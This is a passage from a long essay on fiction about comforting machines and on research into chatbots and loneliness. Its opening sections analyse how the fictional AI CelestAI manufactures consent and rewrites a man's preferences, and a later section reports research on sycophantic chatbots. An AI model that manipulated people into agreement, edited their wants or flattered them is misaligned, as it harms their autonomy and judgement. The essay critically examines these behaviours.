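His alternative has also got worse, largely because of CelestAI, who acted through other people's decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people live in a town. Most of them value life there at 60 points and life in Equestria at 50, and each departure lowers the town's value by half a point. CelestAI first approaches the 24 residents who are ill or desperately lonely, and they leave with good reason. The town is now worth 48 points to everyone else, so they start to leave too. The last resident has to choose between 50 points in Equestria and 10.5 in the town. Everyone has chosen sensibly and nobody has been threatened, but 76 people have ended up with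 a life they had ranked below their old one, a loss that asking people one at a time can't reveal.

A machine in a Strange Horizons story takes consent more seriously, at least in form. It asks Charlie, a visitor to the future, to consent to a simulated tour. When Charlie says "I suppose so" and then "Yeah", the machine explains that it isn't allowed to infer consent and needs a "Yes". This rule ensures that Charlie has said the word, which is all that CelestAI needs as well.

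Lars spends a miserable first month as a pony called Hoppy Times. When he learns that CelestAI could have changed him to enjoy it, he demands to know why she didn't arrange for him to decide he wanted that. Her stare makes him realise that she has. She makes the change, and he takes happily to drink and sex. Elster would normally count a deliberate request as character planning, but here CelestAI did the planning. His distinction between what people do on purpose and what happens behind their backs doesn't quite fit Lars's change, which is both.

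The other uploads vary in how valid the consent is. The dying have a terrible alternative, but CelestAI didn't cause their diseases, so their consent may be as valid as a surgical patient's. Rachel is a child and probably can't consent, yet few readers would send her back to her mother. Her case suggests that a good enough reason can sometimes justify an upload without valid consent. The consent rule also restricts CelestAI somewhat. Williamson's humanoids operated on people who complained, whereas CelestAI has to let the last man on Earth die.

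### Whether Equestria is a good place

In *MLP*, a long essay on the cartoon and its fans, Gwern reports that readers split rather evenly between those who saw the story as a utopia and those who saw it as a horrifying dystopia, though this is an impression rather than a count. According to TV Tropes, some people needed to be told that the story was cosmic horror and not wish fulfilment.

It is easy to argue for Equestria, where almost nobody dies, gets ill or stays lonely against their will, and where Rachel is safe. People can become more intelligent if they would value it, and CelestAI lets some of them die if they ask and convince her it would satisfy their values. The case against Equestria starts with the aliens CelestAI murdered. She gives their interests no weight, and nobody inside is likely to hear about them. Critics can add that the occupants' contentment is worth less because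 CelestAI can edit it, and that no one could stop her if something went wrong.

Some of the dispute over *Friendship is Optimal* comes from people answering different questions. On a forum for readers of another science-fiction series, one contributor calls the story's humans absurdly lucky compared with everyone else who tinkers with building such minds, then asks for tighter consent rules and ethical constraints. Gwern quotes a typical reaction that Equestria "would be hell, but it's better than our world today". Each view is consistent, because a reader can think the outcome is better than a plague of forced smiles, or even than the present, and still think Hanna should have written a better rule.

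Readers who argued online about Lars disagreed over whether CelestAI should have changed what he wanted. One thought that a life of drink and sex was barely a human life, and that CelestAI should have drawn him towards something richer. Another replied that nobody has a duty to be endlessly improvable, and that if Lars likes his life and is glad that he does, she should leave him alone. This reader thought it acceptable to try to change someone's mind by telling them facts they don't know or showing them that two of their wants conflict, but not by humming a tune that happens to overwrite part of their brain. The first reader answered that this distinction would make no difference in practice, because a clever enough persuader could get the same result through small, legitimate steps.

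On the story's eleventh anniversary, Iceman wrote in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) that the story was a product of its time and had not predicted how things turned out. A decade earlier, people had expected an AI to reason in symbols, rewrite its own source code and maximise a utility function, a score for how good each outcome is. They thought programmers would probably get the score wrong. The AI systems built since then look very different. This is a good reason not to treat the story's consumption of galaxies as a forecast. It matters less for Lars's scene, which needs only a persuasive machine, a reason for the machine to seek a yes, and a rule that counts saying yes as consent regardless of how the machine got him to say it.

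### "The Gentle Romance"

Richard Ngo's *The Gentle Romance* (2025) is a much happier story about some of the same themes. Ngo is an AI researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. His hero, an unnamed, solitary programmer, owns augmented-reality glasses but won't turn on their AI assistant because he shudders at the thought of it judging him. He gives in when he gets tired of every app having a different AI. Soon he would rather talk to the assistant than to people, though he and the assistant argue about the future. It tells him that he will one day live in virtual worlds and look back on his present self with love. He accuses it of making things up, and it tells him to wait and see.

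An old friend shows him how she reads her assistant's messages as flashes of colour and shape. He worries about subliminal messages, but learns to do it himself in about a month. Next he uses a service that predicts, in a voice like his own, what he would think after longer reflection. He resents the voice until he notices that its harshness is his own, then records gentler messages for it to learn from. He calls the service his meta-self. With its help he untangles his fears, makes friends and, at its prompting, asks out a woman named Elena.

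A brain scanner replaces the voice's guesswork, and then he runs copies of parts of his mind on distant computers. Shutting them down bothers him, so after weeks of thought he has a neural lace implanted that can write the copies' memories into his brain. Safeguards make him check every edit two or three times. He and Elena marry. When their biological brains eventually begin to slow them down, they lie hand in hand in a hospital while their bodies die, and he "barely feels the transition". They merge into one mind, which Ngo calls "ze" instead of "he". Ze raises three virtual children and joins a group of friends who think together as a hivemind.

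Billions of other people keep their bodies or remain individuals. When the hivemind can't agree on whether to help colonise the stars, it splits up so each member can decide alone. Ngo switches the pronoun back to "he". The man finds being alone strange and lonely, and wonders how he bore it for so many years. He makes his choice at once. Then he thinks of the cynical young man he used to be and loves him, as the assistant said he would.

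Many readers found this beautiful and hopeful, while others called it horrifying. One of them saw a lonely man with only machines to help him, who keeps handing over more of himself until he has nothing left to do but die. Another compared the assistant to the earring. How readers interpret the hospital scene depends on whether they accept functional continuity. Those who accept it think the couple are still alive in a new form, while the rest think they killed themselves and left two very good imitations.

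A defender of the story said that its characters get a chance to reflect before each step and that no boss threatens to sack them if they refuse. This is mostly true, and by the usual conditions for consent they do much better than Lars. But the man objects to being watched, to the picture language, to the voice and to the hivemind, and each objection fades once he is used to the thing. Ze first suspects that joining the hivemind would mean surrendering to conformity, then decides that the wish to be exceptional was really a wish to belong. That may be true, as people do discover such things about themselves, but we would also expect someone to reach this conclusion if machines had been helping them interpret their doubts for decades.

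Ngo's story is a tribute to Marc Stiegler's older story "The Gentle Seduction". One reader joked that Stiegler had written a romance and called it a seduction, while Ngo had done the reverse. The same reader disliked a line comparing the couple's minds to the intertwined roots of two trees, because trees in real forests often choke one another, and asked which partner had spiritually died. Ngo replied that he believes people can gain almost without limit from merging if they are careful and skilful enough. He thinks trees strangle each other because they aren't intelligent enough to cooperate. He added that very few people have the skill today and that he had wanted to show AI supplying most of it.

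This reply is coherent, but it makes the man's consent harder to assess. One skill he needs is telling a good merger from a bad one, and if AI supplies that too, he has no independent check on it. Ngo doesn't say who makes the assistant or what they want, so readers have to take its goodwill on trust. According to one reader's account of an interview, Ngo holds the ideas in his fiction tentatively and doesn't claim they will come true.

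### Does later approval justify the earlier step?

Lars ends up liking his life, and Ngo's hero loves his. One might say that this settles the question of consent in both cases, however they came to feel that way.

The best argument for this is that people can approve of many good changes only after they happen. A child who hates learning to read will probably be glad of it at twenty. In "Paternalism" (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin called this "future-oriented consent", and thought that parents who restrict a child are betting on it. Adults also change in ways they couldn't have endorsed beforehand. Ngo's young man thinks many people are killing time until they die. His later self has lived both lives, so if the two disagree, it seems perverse to side with the young man, who knows less and is unhappier.

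The best argument against treating later approval as a justification is that the change itself can produce the approval. If approval were enough, CelestAI would be free to alter anyone as long as she did it thoroughly, and brainwashing would be wrong only when it left the victim with regrets. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a case in which the earlier self seems to have some authority. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit a great estate and intends to give it to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise not to consent if he changes his mind. Even if he is happy with his new opinions in middle age, she still has a reason to keep her promise.

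Approval here could either be evidence that a change was good for someone or give permission for the change after the fact.

A person's later approval of a change is evidence that it was good for her only if she would have been less likely to approve had it been bad for her. Suppose you think a friend's move abroad was equally likely to be good or bad for her. Suppose also that 80% of people who benefit from such a move later approve of it, as do 40% of those it harms, because they get used to things. If she approves, the probability that the move was good for her rises from 50% to about 67%. But if a machine can make everyone approve, whether the move helped or harmed them, her approval leaves the probability at 50%. Lars's complaints during his first month were decent evidence that his new life was bad for him. The alteration replaced them with approval, which is very weak evidence that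 his new life was good for him.

Later approval doesn't seem to count as permission. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without asking has wronged her even if she is delighted with the result. Dworkin's bet works for children because they can't yet decide such things for themselves, but it is hard to extend to an adult who could have been asked. Ngo's hero needs no permission after the fact, since he agreed to each step at the time. His later happiness can support the view that he chose well, provided the machines haven't manufactured it.

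### Two tests

How pleased the person is at the end therefore can't be used to distinguish growth from capture. One test is whether the change would still happen if the person knew in advance how the machine would cause it. A piano teacher can explain her methods and they will still work, but CelestAI could hardly have told Lars that she was going to get him drunk, upload him, and let him suffer until he asked her to change him.

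The test owes much to the reader who objected to the tune, and it has the weakness the other reader noticed. A patient persuader might use only methods it could openly explain and still lead someone anywhere. The result also depends on how far back one starts. By the time Lars asks CelestAI to alter him, he has worked out what she did and apparently goes ahead anyway, so the alteration passes if it is judged by itself.

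The second test is whether people can go back, live the old way for long enough to judge it, and decide against the change. It draws on Elster's idea that a preference formed merely by adapting to the available options tends to reverse when the options do. Some emigrants go home, which makes the approval of those who stay more convincing. A shortage of regrets is suspicious when the change has removed people's ability to have them, but not in itself, since hardly anyone regrets learning to read.

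| Change | Would it survive a full explanation? | Can the person go back and refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| The man learns the picture language | Yes, he follows a tutorial | Yes, he can take off the glasses |
| He makes his inner voice kinder | Yes, he does it himself | Probably |
| He has the neural lace implanted | Yes, as far as Ngo tells us | Perhaps, with more surgery |
| He and Elena give up their bodies | Yes, as far as Ngo tells us | No |
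| Lars uploads | No | No |
| CelestAI alters Lars's tastes | Apparently | Only if he asks, and he no longer wants to |

Ngo gives his hero something like the second test when the hivemind splits up. But a man who is suddenly alone after decades in company will feel lonely whether the hivemind was good for him or he had merely come to depend on it. He might have learned more from a year alone than from a moment. He can reconsider joining the hivemind, but he can't reverse the choice he made in the hospital, because he can't return to his body.

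Both tests are most useful before the irreversible step, but Ngo's hero is oddly more cautious about a step that might be reversible. He thinks about the neural lace for weeks, though a surgeon might be able to remove it, while Ngo gives the decision to die in the hospital a single sentence.

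## Withdrawal from other people

In fiction, artificial company usually draws people away from each other. They find the machine kinder or less trouble than their families and stop making an effort with them. Cave and Dihal call this fear of becoming redundant to each other "alienation". "The Gentle Romance" is an exception, in which the assistant pushes a solitary man towards Elena and, eventually, a circle of friends.

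### Alone, lonely and unneeded

Someone can be redundant, meaning that nobody needs her, without being alone or lonely. A person is needed if somebody else has to turn to her for something and would do worse without her. Being alone means having little or no contact with other people, which an observer could measure. Loneliness is a feeling, and psychologists usually define it as a gap between the contact someone has and the contact she wants.

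Being alone, being lonely and feeling useless are different things. Vashti, in "The Machine Stops", is nearly always alone but isn't lonely, and an essay in UnHerd calls her relationship with her son the most awkward thing in her life. A nurse who has just moved to a new city may be lonely even though twenty patients need her. A grandfather whose loving family won't let him help with anything may be neither alone nor lonely, and still feel useless.

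Fiction had hermits and lonely people before it had robots. Stories about artificial company add the grandfather's complaint and extend it to a whole society. A good enough machine could relieve loneliness while making this complaint more common. The complaint would be most extreme in private simulated worlds like Béchard's, where nobody could be of any use to anybody else.

### "The Veldt"

Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" first appeared in the *Saturday Evening Post* in September 1950 as "The World the Children Made". George and Lydia Hadley have bought a Happylife Home, which cooks for the family, dresses them and rocks them to sleep. Its nursery turns the thoughts of their children, Peter and Wendy, into a place they can see, hear and smell. Lately the place is always the same African grassland, with lions feeding on something in the distance and screams that sound oddly familiar.

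Lydia is the first to object. She wants to shut the house off for a few days so she can fry George's eggs and darn his socks. She says the house is now wife, mother and nursemaid, and she can't compete with it. She has noticed George smoking and drinking more each day, and tells him he is "beginning to feel unnecessary too".

George finds his old wallet on the nursery floor, chewed and bloody. A psychologist, David McClean, tells the Hadleys that the room has replaced them in their children's affections and that they should turn everything off and start again. Peter is appalled at the idea of tying his own shoes. When George throws the switches, the children sob until he allows them one more minute in the nursery. They call their parents in and lock them inside, and as the lions approach, the Hadleys realise why the screams sounded familiar. McClean arrives to find the children having a picnic,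 and Wendy offers him a cup of tea.

"The Veldt" is about two parents who bought a house so that they would have less to do for their children, and the house did what they wanted. The lions make the story frightening but add little to its argument, since real nurseries pose no such danger. Lydia's complaint is weaker where it concerns chores such as darning socks, because a mother whose house does the chores can still comfort, teach and discipline her children. The nursery matters more than the rest of the house because it also gives the children company and somewhere to go when they are upset.

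McClean has another explanation: George spoiled the children and then suddenly began to refuse them things. He says their Santa Claus has become a Scrooge. He may be right, but if children value their father only for the treats he gives them, a room that gives better ones can replace him.

### "Helen O'Loy"

Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" appeared in *Astounding* in December 1938. Dave repairs robots, and Phil, the narrator, is a doctor. In an unsympathetic retelling, Strange Horizons says that their twin girlfriends "understandably dumped them". Dave had wanted to follow the latest attempt to send a rocket to Venus, while his girlfriend wanted to watch her favourite actor. The two men share a house and would rather not cook or clean, so they order a household robot in the shape of a girl and give her emotions.

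Dave switches Helen O'Loy on while Phil is away for three weeks. She learns about love from romantic serials and falls for Dave, who hides from her and then flees to the country. He misses her, relents and marries her. Over the years Phil adds lines to her face so that she seems to age with her husband. When Dave dies, she asks Phil to destroy her with acid and bury her beside Dave so that nobody will ever know what she was, and he does. Phil has never married, because there was no one else like Helen.

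Del Rey plainly approves, and it is hard to say what Dave has lost. He is neither alone nor lonely, and he even seems to be needed, since Helen won't outlive him. She does make demands, and weeps when he ignores her, but she asks only for Dave himself. As far as del Rey tells us, she never wants him to miss a rocket launch for something that bores him.

Other people bear the losses. The twin disappears from the story after a few lines, and Phil spends his life comparing women with the robot another man married. Auxiliary Memory's *Love, Sex, Feminism & Robots* (2018), a personal blog post, recounts how its writer read the story as a child and saw it as a wistful romance about two men in love with the same robot. He now wonders whether replacing women with robots is the ultimate rejection of them.

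### Whose desires and whose work

Cave and Dihal's scheme is about people in general, but in "Helen O'Loy" the machine satisfies men's desires and makes women redundant. In *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata*, Adams (2020) examines the scheme in terms of gender and argues that people's hopes and fears about a female machine can't easily be separated. She also thinks that companies give assistants such as Siri and Alexa female identities partly to reconcile these hopes and fears, by associating the technology with traditional femininity. Presumably people find a machine that might outthink them less alarming if it sounds like a helpful woman.

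Fictional machines have long replaced women as workers as well as companions. *Paradoxes of Perfection*, a chapter on artificial women, describes Elizabeth W. Bellamy's comic story "Ely's Automatic Housemaid" (1899), in which a male inventor supplies a mechanical cook, Bridget, and a mechanical housemaid, Juliana. Adams notes that when companies promise to free users for more important work, they are judging the work the assistant does, much of which women of colour have historically done.

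This complicates Lydia Hadley's complaint, because being needed is not always good for the person who is needed. A woman whose husband can't cook is needed at every dinner, and she might be glad to leave the cooking to Bridget. Lydia misses cooking, but Bradbury never shows a wife who doesn't. Whether it is bad for machines to make people unnecessary therefore depends partly on who was doing the work and whether they had chosen to do it.

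### "Her"

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Theodore Twombly writes personal letters for a company that sells them. He has written one man's love letters for years and knows from a photograph that the woman who receives them has a crooked tooth. His own marriage is ending. He buys a talking operating system named Samantha, who sorts his email, laughs at his jokes and sends his best letters to a publisher. They fall in love. When he meets his wife, Catherine, to sign the divorce papers, she says he always wanted a wife without the challenge of dealing with anything real.

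Catherine is only partly right, because Samantha gets jealous, sulks and worries about not having a body. She also outgrows Theodore. When he asks whether she talks to anyone else, she says she is talking to 8,316 others and in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards, all the operating systems leave together for somewhere she can't describe. Theodore writes Catherine an apology and goes up to the roof with his friend Amy, whose operating system has also left.

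Unlike Helen, who needed Dave, Samantha can do without Theodore. A lover who depends on a companion like Samantha can lose it even if it never becomes superhuman, because a company can close the service or change the character's personality. There are already reports of users in distress after outages and updates.

Jonze is kinder to Theodore in *Her* than Bradbury is to the Hadleys in "The Veldt", because Theodore still has Amy when the operating systems leave. She had remained his friend throughout, partly because they could talk to each other about their operating systems. If Samantha had stayed for twenty years, he might have had nobody to sit with on the roof. Theodore's job, writing personal letters for other people, also shows that people can replace one another without any artificial intelligence. The woman with the crooked tooth has been receiving affectionate letters written by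 a stranger instead of her partner.

### The displacement argument

Put together, the stories suggest an argument like this:

1. People need to be needed by other people.
2. A companion that asks nothing is easier company than a person.
3. Easier company displaces harder company.
4. So as such companions spread, people need one another less.
5. So everyone loses something, including people who never use one.

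Some evidence supports the first premise. Stephanie Brown and colleagues (2003) followed 423 older married couples for five years and found that people who helped others were less likely to die in that time, whereas receiving help made no clear difference. The researchers allowed for differences in health, but perhaps not completely, and people in failing health can't do much for their neighbours. Even if helping others is good for people, too much of it can exhaust them, as nursing a parent with dementia can. The premise should be that people need to be needed to some extent, for things they are willing to give.

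The second premise doesn't fit Helen or Samantha very well, but it fits most real chatbots, which don't turn to their users for comfort. The third is the most doubtful, because people keep dogs, watch television and read novels without giving up their friends. A machine could even give people more time for their friends by finishing their work sooner.

A person who never buys a companion still loses something when a friend stops asking her for help, and she has no say in it. In a made-up example, ten friends each have one problem a week to take to somebody. If they all ask each other, each gets asked about once a week. Asking a machine instead saves the asker 2 units of trouble and embarrassment, but being asked is worth 3 units to the friend.

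| | The others ask friends | The others ask the machine |
|---|---|---|
| You ask a friend | 3 | 0 |
| You ask the machine | 5 | 2 |

Whatever the others do, you gain 2 units by asking the machine. The same is true for each of them, so all ten switch, and each ends up with 2 units instead of 3. If one person refuses to switch, she ends up with nothing, because she keeps asking the others and nobody asks her. This is the kind of collective problem that leads to overfishing, where each person's sensible choice harms somebody else.

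The result depends on the figure of 3. If the friends found each other's problems tedious, so that being asked was worth only 1 unit, they would all be better off with the machine. The result also assumes that people count only their own convenience. Many would gladly ask a friend if they knew she would enjoy it, but they often don't know. When Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake (2008) had people ask strangers to fill in questionnaires, the askers expected to have to approach about twice as many strangers as they actually had to. Someone who takes her troubles to a chatbot may believe she is sparing her friends.

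Ten friends can also agree to ring each other, which is far easier than getting rival firms to give up a machine. It is harder for a town of strangers, because people cannot make agreements with neighbours they never met, such as one they would have met by borrowing a ladder.

### Does talking to a chatbot make people less lonely?

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the most encouraging results. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot or another person, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale after talking to either the chatbot or the person, and rose by about 5 points among those who did nothing. The other person was a stranger recruited from the same online job site, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how a chatbot compares with a friend. The researchers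 excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited for failing a comprehension check, though the results held with those people included.

In another experiment, an affectionate companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant by 2.1. The difference seemed to depend mostly on whether people felt heard.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

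In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's inner workings to make it warmer or colder. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

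| Study | Length | What the researchers compared | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Before and after a chat | Fell by about 7 points out of 100 |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | A daily chat with a daily questionnaire | Fell after each chat, and over the week in both groups |
| UBC | 2 weeks | A chatbot, a fellow student and a journal | Fell only with the student |
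| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Styles of chatbot and topics | Fell slightly overall, but was higher among heavy users |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warmer and colder chatbots | No clear difference on a combined measure of loneliness and social ties |

Much of the conflict between findings comes from when loneliness is measured. In the one-week experiment, people were about 6 points less lonely after each session than before it. But loneliness also fell from day to day in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day with the chatbot and 1.4 without it. The chats gave relief each time, with no sign that the relief built up. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which assigned people to either use the companion app Replika or play word games for 21 days, likewise found no overall effect on their social lives.

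The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. It can do better than fifteen minutes of doing nothing and still do worse than a fellow student, whom the participant might see again the next day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the students had briefly met their partners face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The earlier meeting and any lack of memory in the chatbot would both favour the human partner, but people typically have these advantages.

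Fang and colleagues' study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness could be due to the holidays or the season. Socialising fell slightly too. People who spent longer with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely or sociable they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to spend, and someone having a bad month may talk to ChatGPT more and see fewer friends.

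Kirk and colleagues randomised how warm the model was. People at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over the same weeks, people became sadder about ending their conversations. About 23% of participants wanted the model more while liking it less, the pattern Berridge suspected in the rats with electrodes. The warmest version was less popular than a moderately warm one, so a machine that is too friendly can put people off.

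### Does it displace people?

The displacement argument needs evidence that people see less of one another, and loneliness scores can't settle it, because Dave would report little loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with invented personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, which largely accounted for their lower well-being. But the researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so the users may have turned to chatbots because their friends had moved away.

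A chatbot might also make people's company seem worse. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with a total of 3,075 participants on chatbots that readily affirm whatever users think. After three weeks, people were nearly as likely to take personal problems to such a chatbot as to close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social lives. Most people preferred this kind of chatbot to the alternatives because it made them feel understood, though they did not think its advice was better. Phil has a similar problem in "Helen O'Loy", where he never marries because no woman compares with the robot Helen.

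In the best test of displacement, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. The two-week group became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw people in person more often. They didn't spend less time working.

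The effect on loneliness is small. If the two groups had started out equally lonely, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the control group about 53% of the time. People knew which group they were in, and 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the others. General mood didn't improve. Still, two weeks later, when people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness remained among the 442 who answered a follow-up survey.

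Few of these people had been using ChatGPT as a friend. About 84% used it mainly for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of conversation topics. In the two-week group, 7.7% of the written answers mentioned asking other people for something the writer would otherwise have asked an AI for, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. The third premise may therefore focus on the wrong kind of machine, since an assistant that offers no companionship could still give people less reason to turn to each other.

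That is close to Lydia Hadley's complaint, but Zhao and colleagues measured only the people who asked, so their results don't show how the aunt felt about being asked. She may have been pleased to hear from her nephew, or she may have been busy, and the claim that everyone loses depends on which is more common. Cookbooks and search engines had also long spared people the need to ask, though for fewer kinds of question.

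### People with no company to lose

The displacement argument depends on there being human company to displace, and Joshua Barbeau, a 33-year-old freelance writer in a town north of Toronto, had very little. Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* reprints the opening of Jason Fagone's newspaper account of him. Anxiety and depression had kept him in near-isolation for years before the pandemic. He lived in a basement apartment, and on many days he left it only to walk his dog, usually in the middle of the night. His fiancée, Jessica Pereira, had died of a liver disease eight years earlier, at 23. In September 2020 he paid $5 to use the website Project December and made a chatbot that imitated her.

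Barbeau said the conversations helped him, and Fagone, who spent months interviewing him, believed him. While he chatted, his memories of her felt vivid again. Some readers were horrified, and others wrote to him about people they had lost. It would be unreasonable to tell him he should have been talking to his friends instead. For someone in his position, the conversations should be compared with doing nothing for 15 minutes, which made De Freitas's participants lonelier.

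His chatbot also differed from Samantha and Helen in having a fixed lifespan, since the site allowed only a limited number of exchanges before the chatbot "died". It brought him some human contact as well, because he asked Jessica's family for permission before talking to Fagone, who then interviewed her mother and sisters.

One man's account can't show what usually happens to isolated people, and one result from the trial by Fang and colleagues is discouraging. Among people who already socialised little, those assigned personal conversations socialised even less by the end. The effect was small and came from one of many exploratory comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

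The collective problem affects isolated people too. A man who knows nobody today might meet a neighbour next month because the neighbour needs help with a broken computer. If the neighbour asks a chatbot instead, the two won't meet, and neither will know they missed the chance. Taking away the isolated man's chatbot wouldn't make the neighbour visit, and would leave him with only the dog for company.

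## What a story can show about real machines

Vashti, Aurora, Lars and the neighbour with the broken computer are all invented. Whether their stories can teach anyone about real machines depends on how a reader uses them. A story can be a thought experiment about value, an illustration of a mechanism that someone has argued for on other grounds, or a forecast. People switch between these uses without noticing, and a story that is excellent for one may be useless for another.

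### Three uses

"The Whispering Earring" works best as a thought experiment about value. A topaz that is always right doesn't have to be realistic, because the story is a way of finding out what a reader cares about when bad advice isn't the problem. This works only if she keeps the stipulations in mind and her verdict depends on the advice rather than on something else, such as the wearers' wasted brains. She can check by changing one detail at a time. If she still objects to an earring that leaves the brain healthy, her objection is probably to the advice.

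A story can illustrate a claim about real machines without being evidence for it. The man in Forster's air-ship who feels his arm muscles instead of picking up his Book helps readers picture unused abilities fading, but the evidence that they fade comes from places like the control rooms Bainbridge described. An illustration is good if the evidence holds without it and if things go wrong for the same reason in the story as in the real cases. Forster's story only partly meets the second condition, because selective breeding also weakens the people in his world.

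A forecast has to be specific enough to turn out wrong, and its author needs some reason for expecting it. People often admire Forster for foreseeing video calls in 1909, but a fair score would also count the air-ships, the underground cities and the single size of bed, as well as other stories from 1909 that are no longer reprinted because their predictions were wrong. Frederik Pohl, paraphrasing Asimov, thought that a good science-fiction story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam", a line that Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) quote with approval in *The Science Fiction Science Method*. The traffic jam is harder to predict than the automobile, and predicting it is more useful. It is also closer to what temptation stories attempt, since it results from many people accepting the same convenience.

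### Yudkowsky's objection

When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, tried to introduce people to the subject, more than half of them began by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that this is a mistake even when nobody claims that the films are true. Fictional evidence means a story's events treated as observations of the real world.

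The simplest part of Yudkowsky's argument is that the machines in a film win or lose because a scriptwriter decided they should, perhaps for reasons unrelated to what the scriptwriter thinks is likely. Yudkowsky once forgot this himself. Someone had suggested that the novelist Vernor Vinge expected little from connecting brains to computers, because the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime* didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the traveller had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was making excuses for a fictional character.

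A story's author also has to choose one version of events, even if the characters are uncertain about them. Yudkowsky parodies a story that leaves the uncertainty in, with a hero who creeps through an alien spacecraft holding a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Extra details make a scene easier to picture but less likely to happen. If a story depends on ten independent details and each is 70% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 3%.

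Yudkowsky also complains that films get people discussing possibilities without enough evidence to single them out. "Will machines keep us in pods, as in *The Matrix*?" picks one future from an enormous number of equally detailed ones. He measures the evidence needed to justify that choice in bits, each of which doubles the odds. If the pod future starts at odds of 1 to 2^100, it takes 98 bits to bring it to 1 to 4, where it is worth discussing, and another ten to make it almost certain. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find the right question, and someone who starts from the film has skipped that step.

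Then there is vividness. Hardly anyone literally believes these films, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series. But a scene that comes to mind easily tends to feel more probable than it is, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. According to Yudkowsky, people end up treating the film as a historical case from some other planet. You propose building a very clever AI, and they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war. Worst of all, in his view, remembered fictions do people's thinking for them, "the deadliest convenience of all". (This is more or less a temptation story in which the machine is a film.)

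### Why warnings outnumber happy outcomes

Even if every writer tried hard to forecast, readers would see a skewed sample of futures, mostly ones with trouble that somebody can struggle against. A future in which everyone is content makes a weak plot. The bleakest futures also make weak plots. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning and nothing replaces it.

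Suppose, with invented numbers, that machines of comfort would turn out well in 80 of 100 possible futures and badly in 20. Writers find a plot in half of the bad futures and in one in forty of the good ones, so they produce ten warnings and two happy stories. A reader who took the stories as a fair sample would put the chance of trouble at 83% rather than 20%. If 80 of the futures were bad instead, she would find 80 warnings for every happy story and put the chance at about 99%. She would see mostly warnings either way, so she can learn very little from how many there are. This bias in the stories doesn't show that the machines are safe, either.

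*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) gives a rough idea of how badly fictional machines behave. The researchers had a language model recall moments from 824 works in which a robot or AI made an important decision, then asked people which decisions they would want the machine to make. On the questions that people had labelled, the fictional machines' choices matched human judgement only 21.2% of the time. The researchers relied on the model's memory rather than the works themselves, and it got some plots wrong, including the reason for the nuclear strike in *The Terminator*. They also asked the model for ethical and unethical decisions, which leaves out much uneventful good service.

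That omission matters for temptation stories, where the problem is good, uneventful service. The Happylife Home in "The Veldt" would do well on a question about whether to cook the children's dinner. A test that judges each decision separately could pass a machine even if its acceptable decisions together leave its owners with nothing to do.

Temptation stories are also skewed because the plot usually needs somebody who notices what is happening, such as Kuno or old Hallstrom. In a real case, perhaps nobody would. The stories can also make machines seem harder to give up than they are, because they leave out the many labour-saving devices that people use for a few weeks and then put away in a cupboard.

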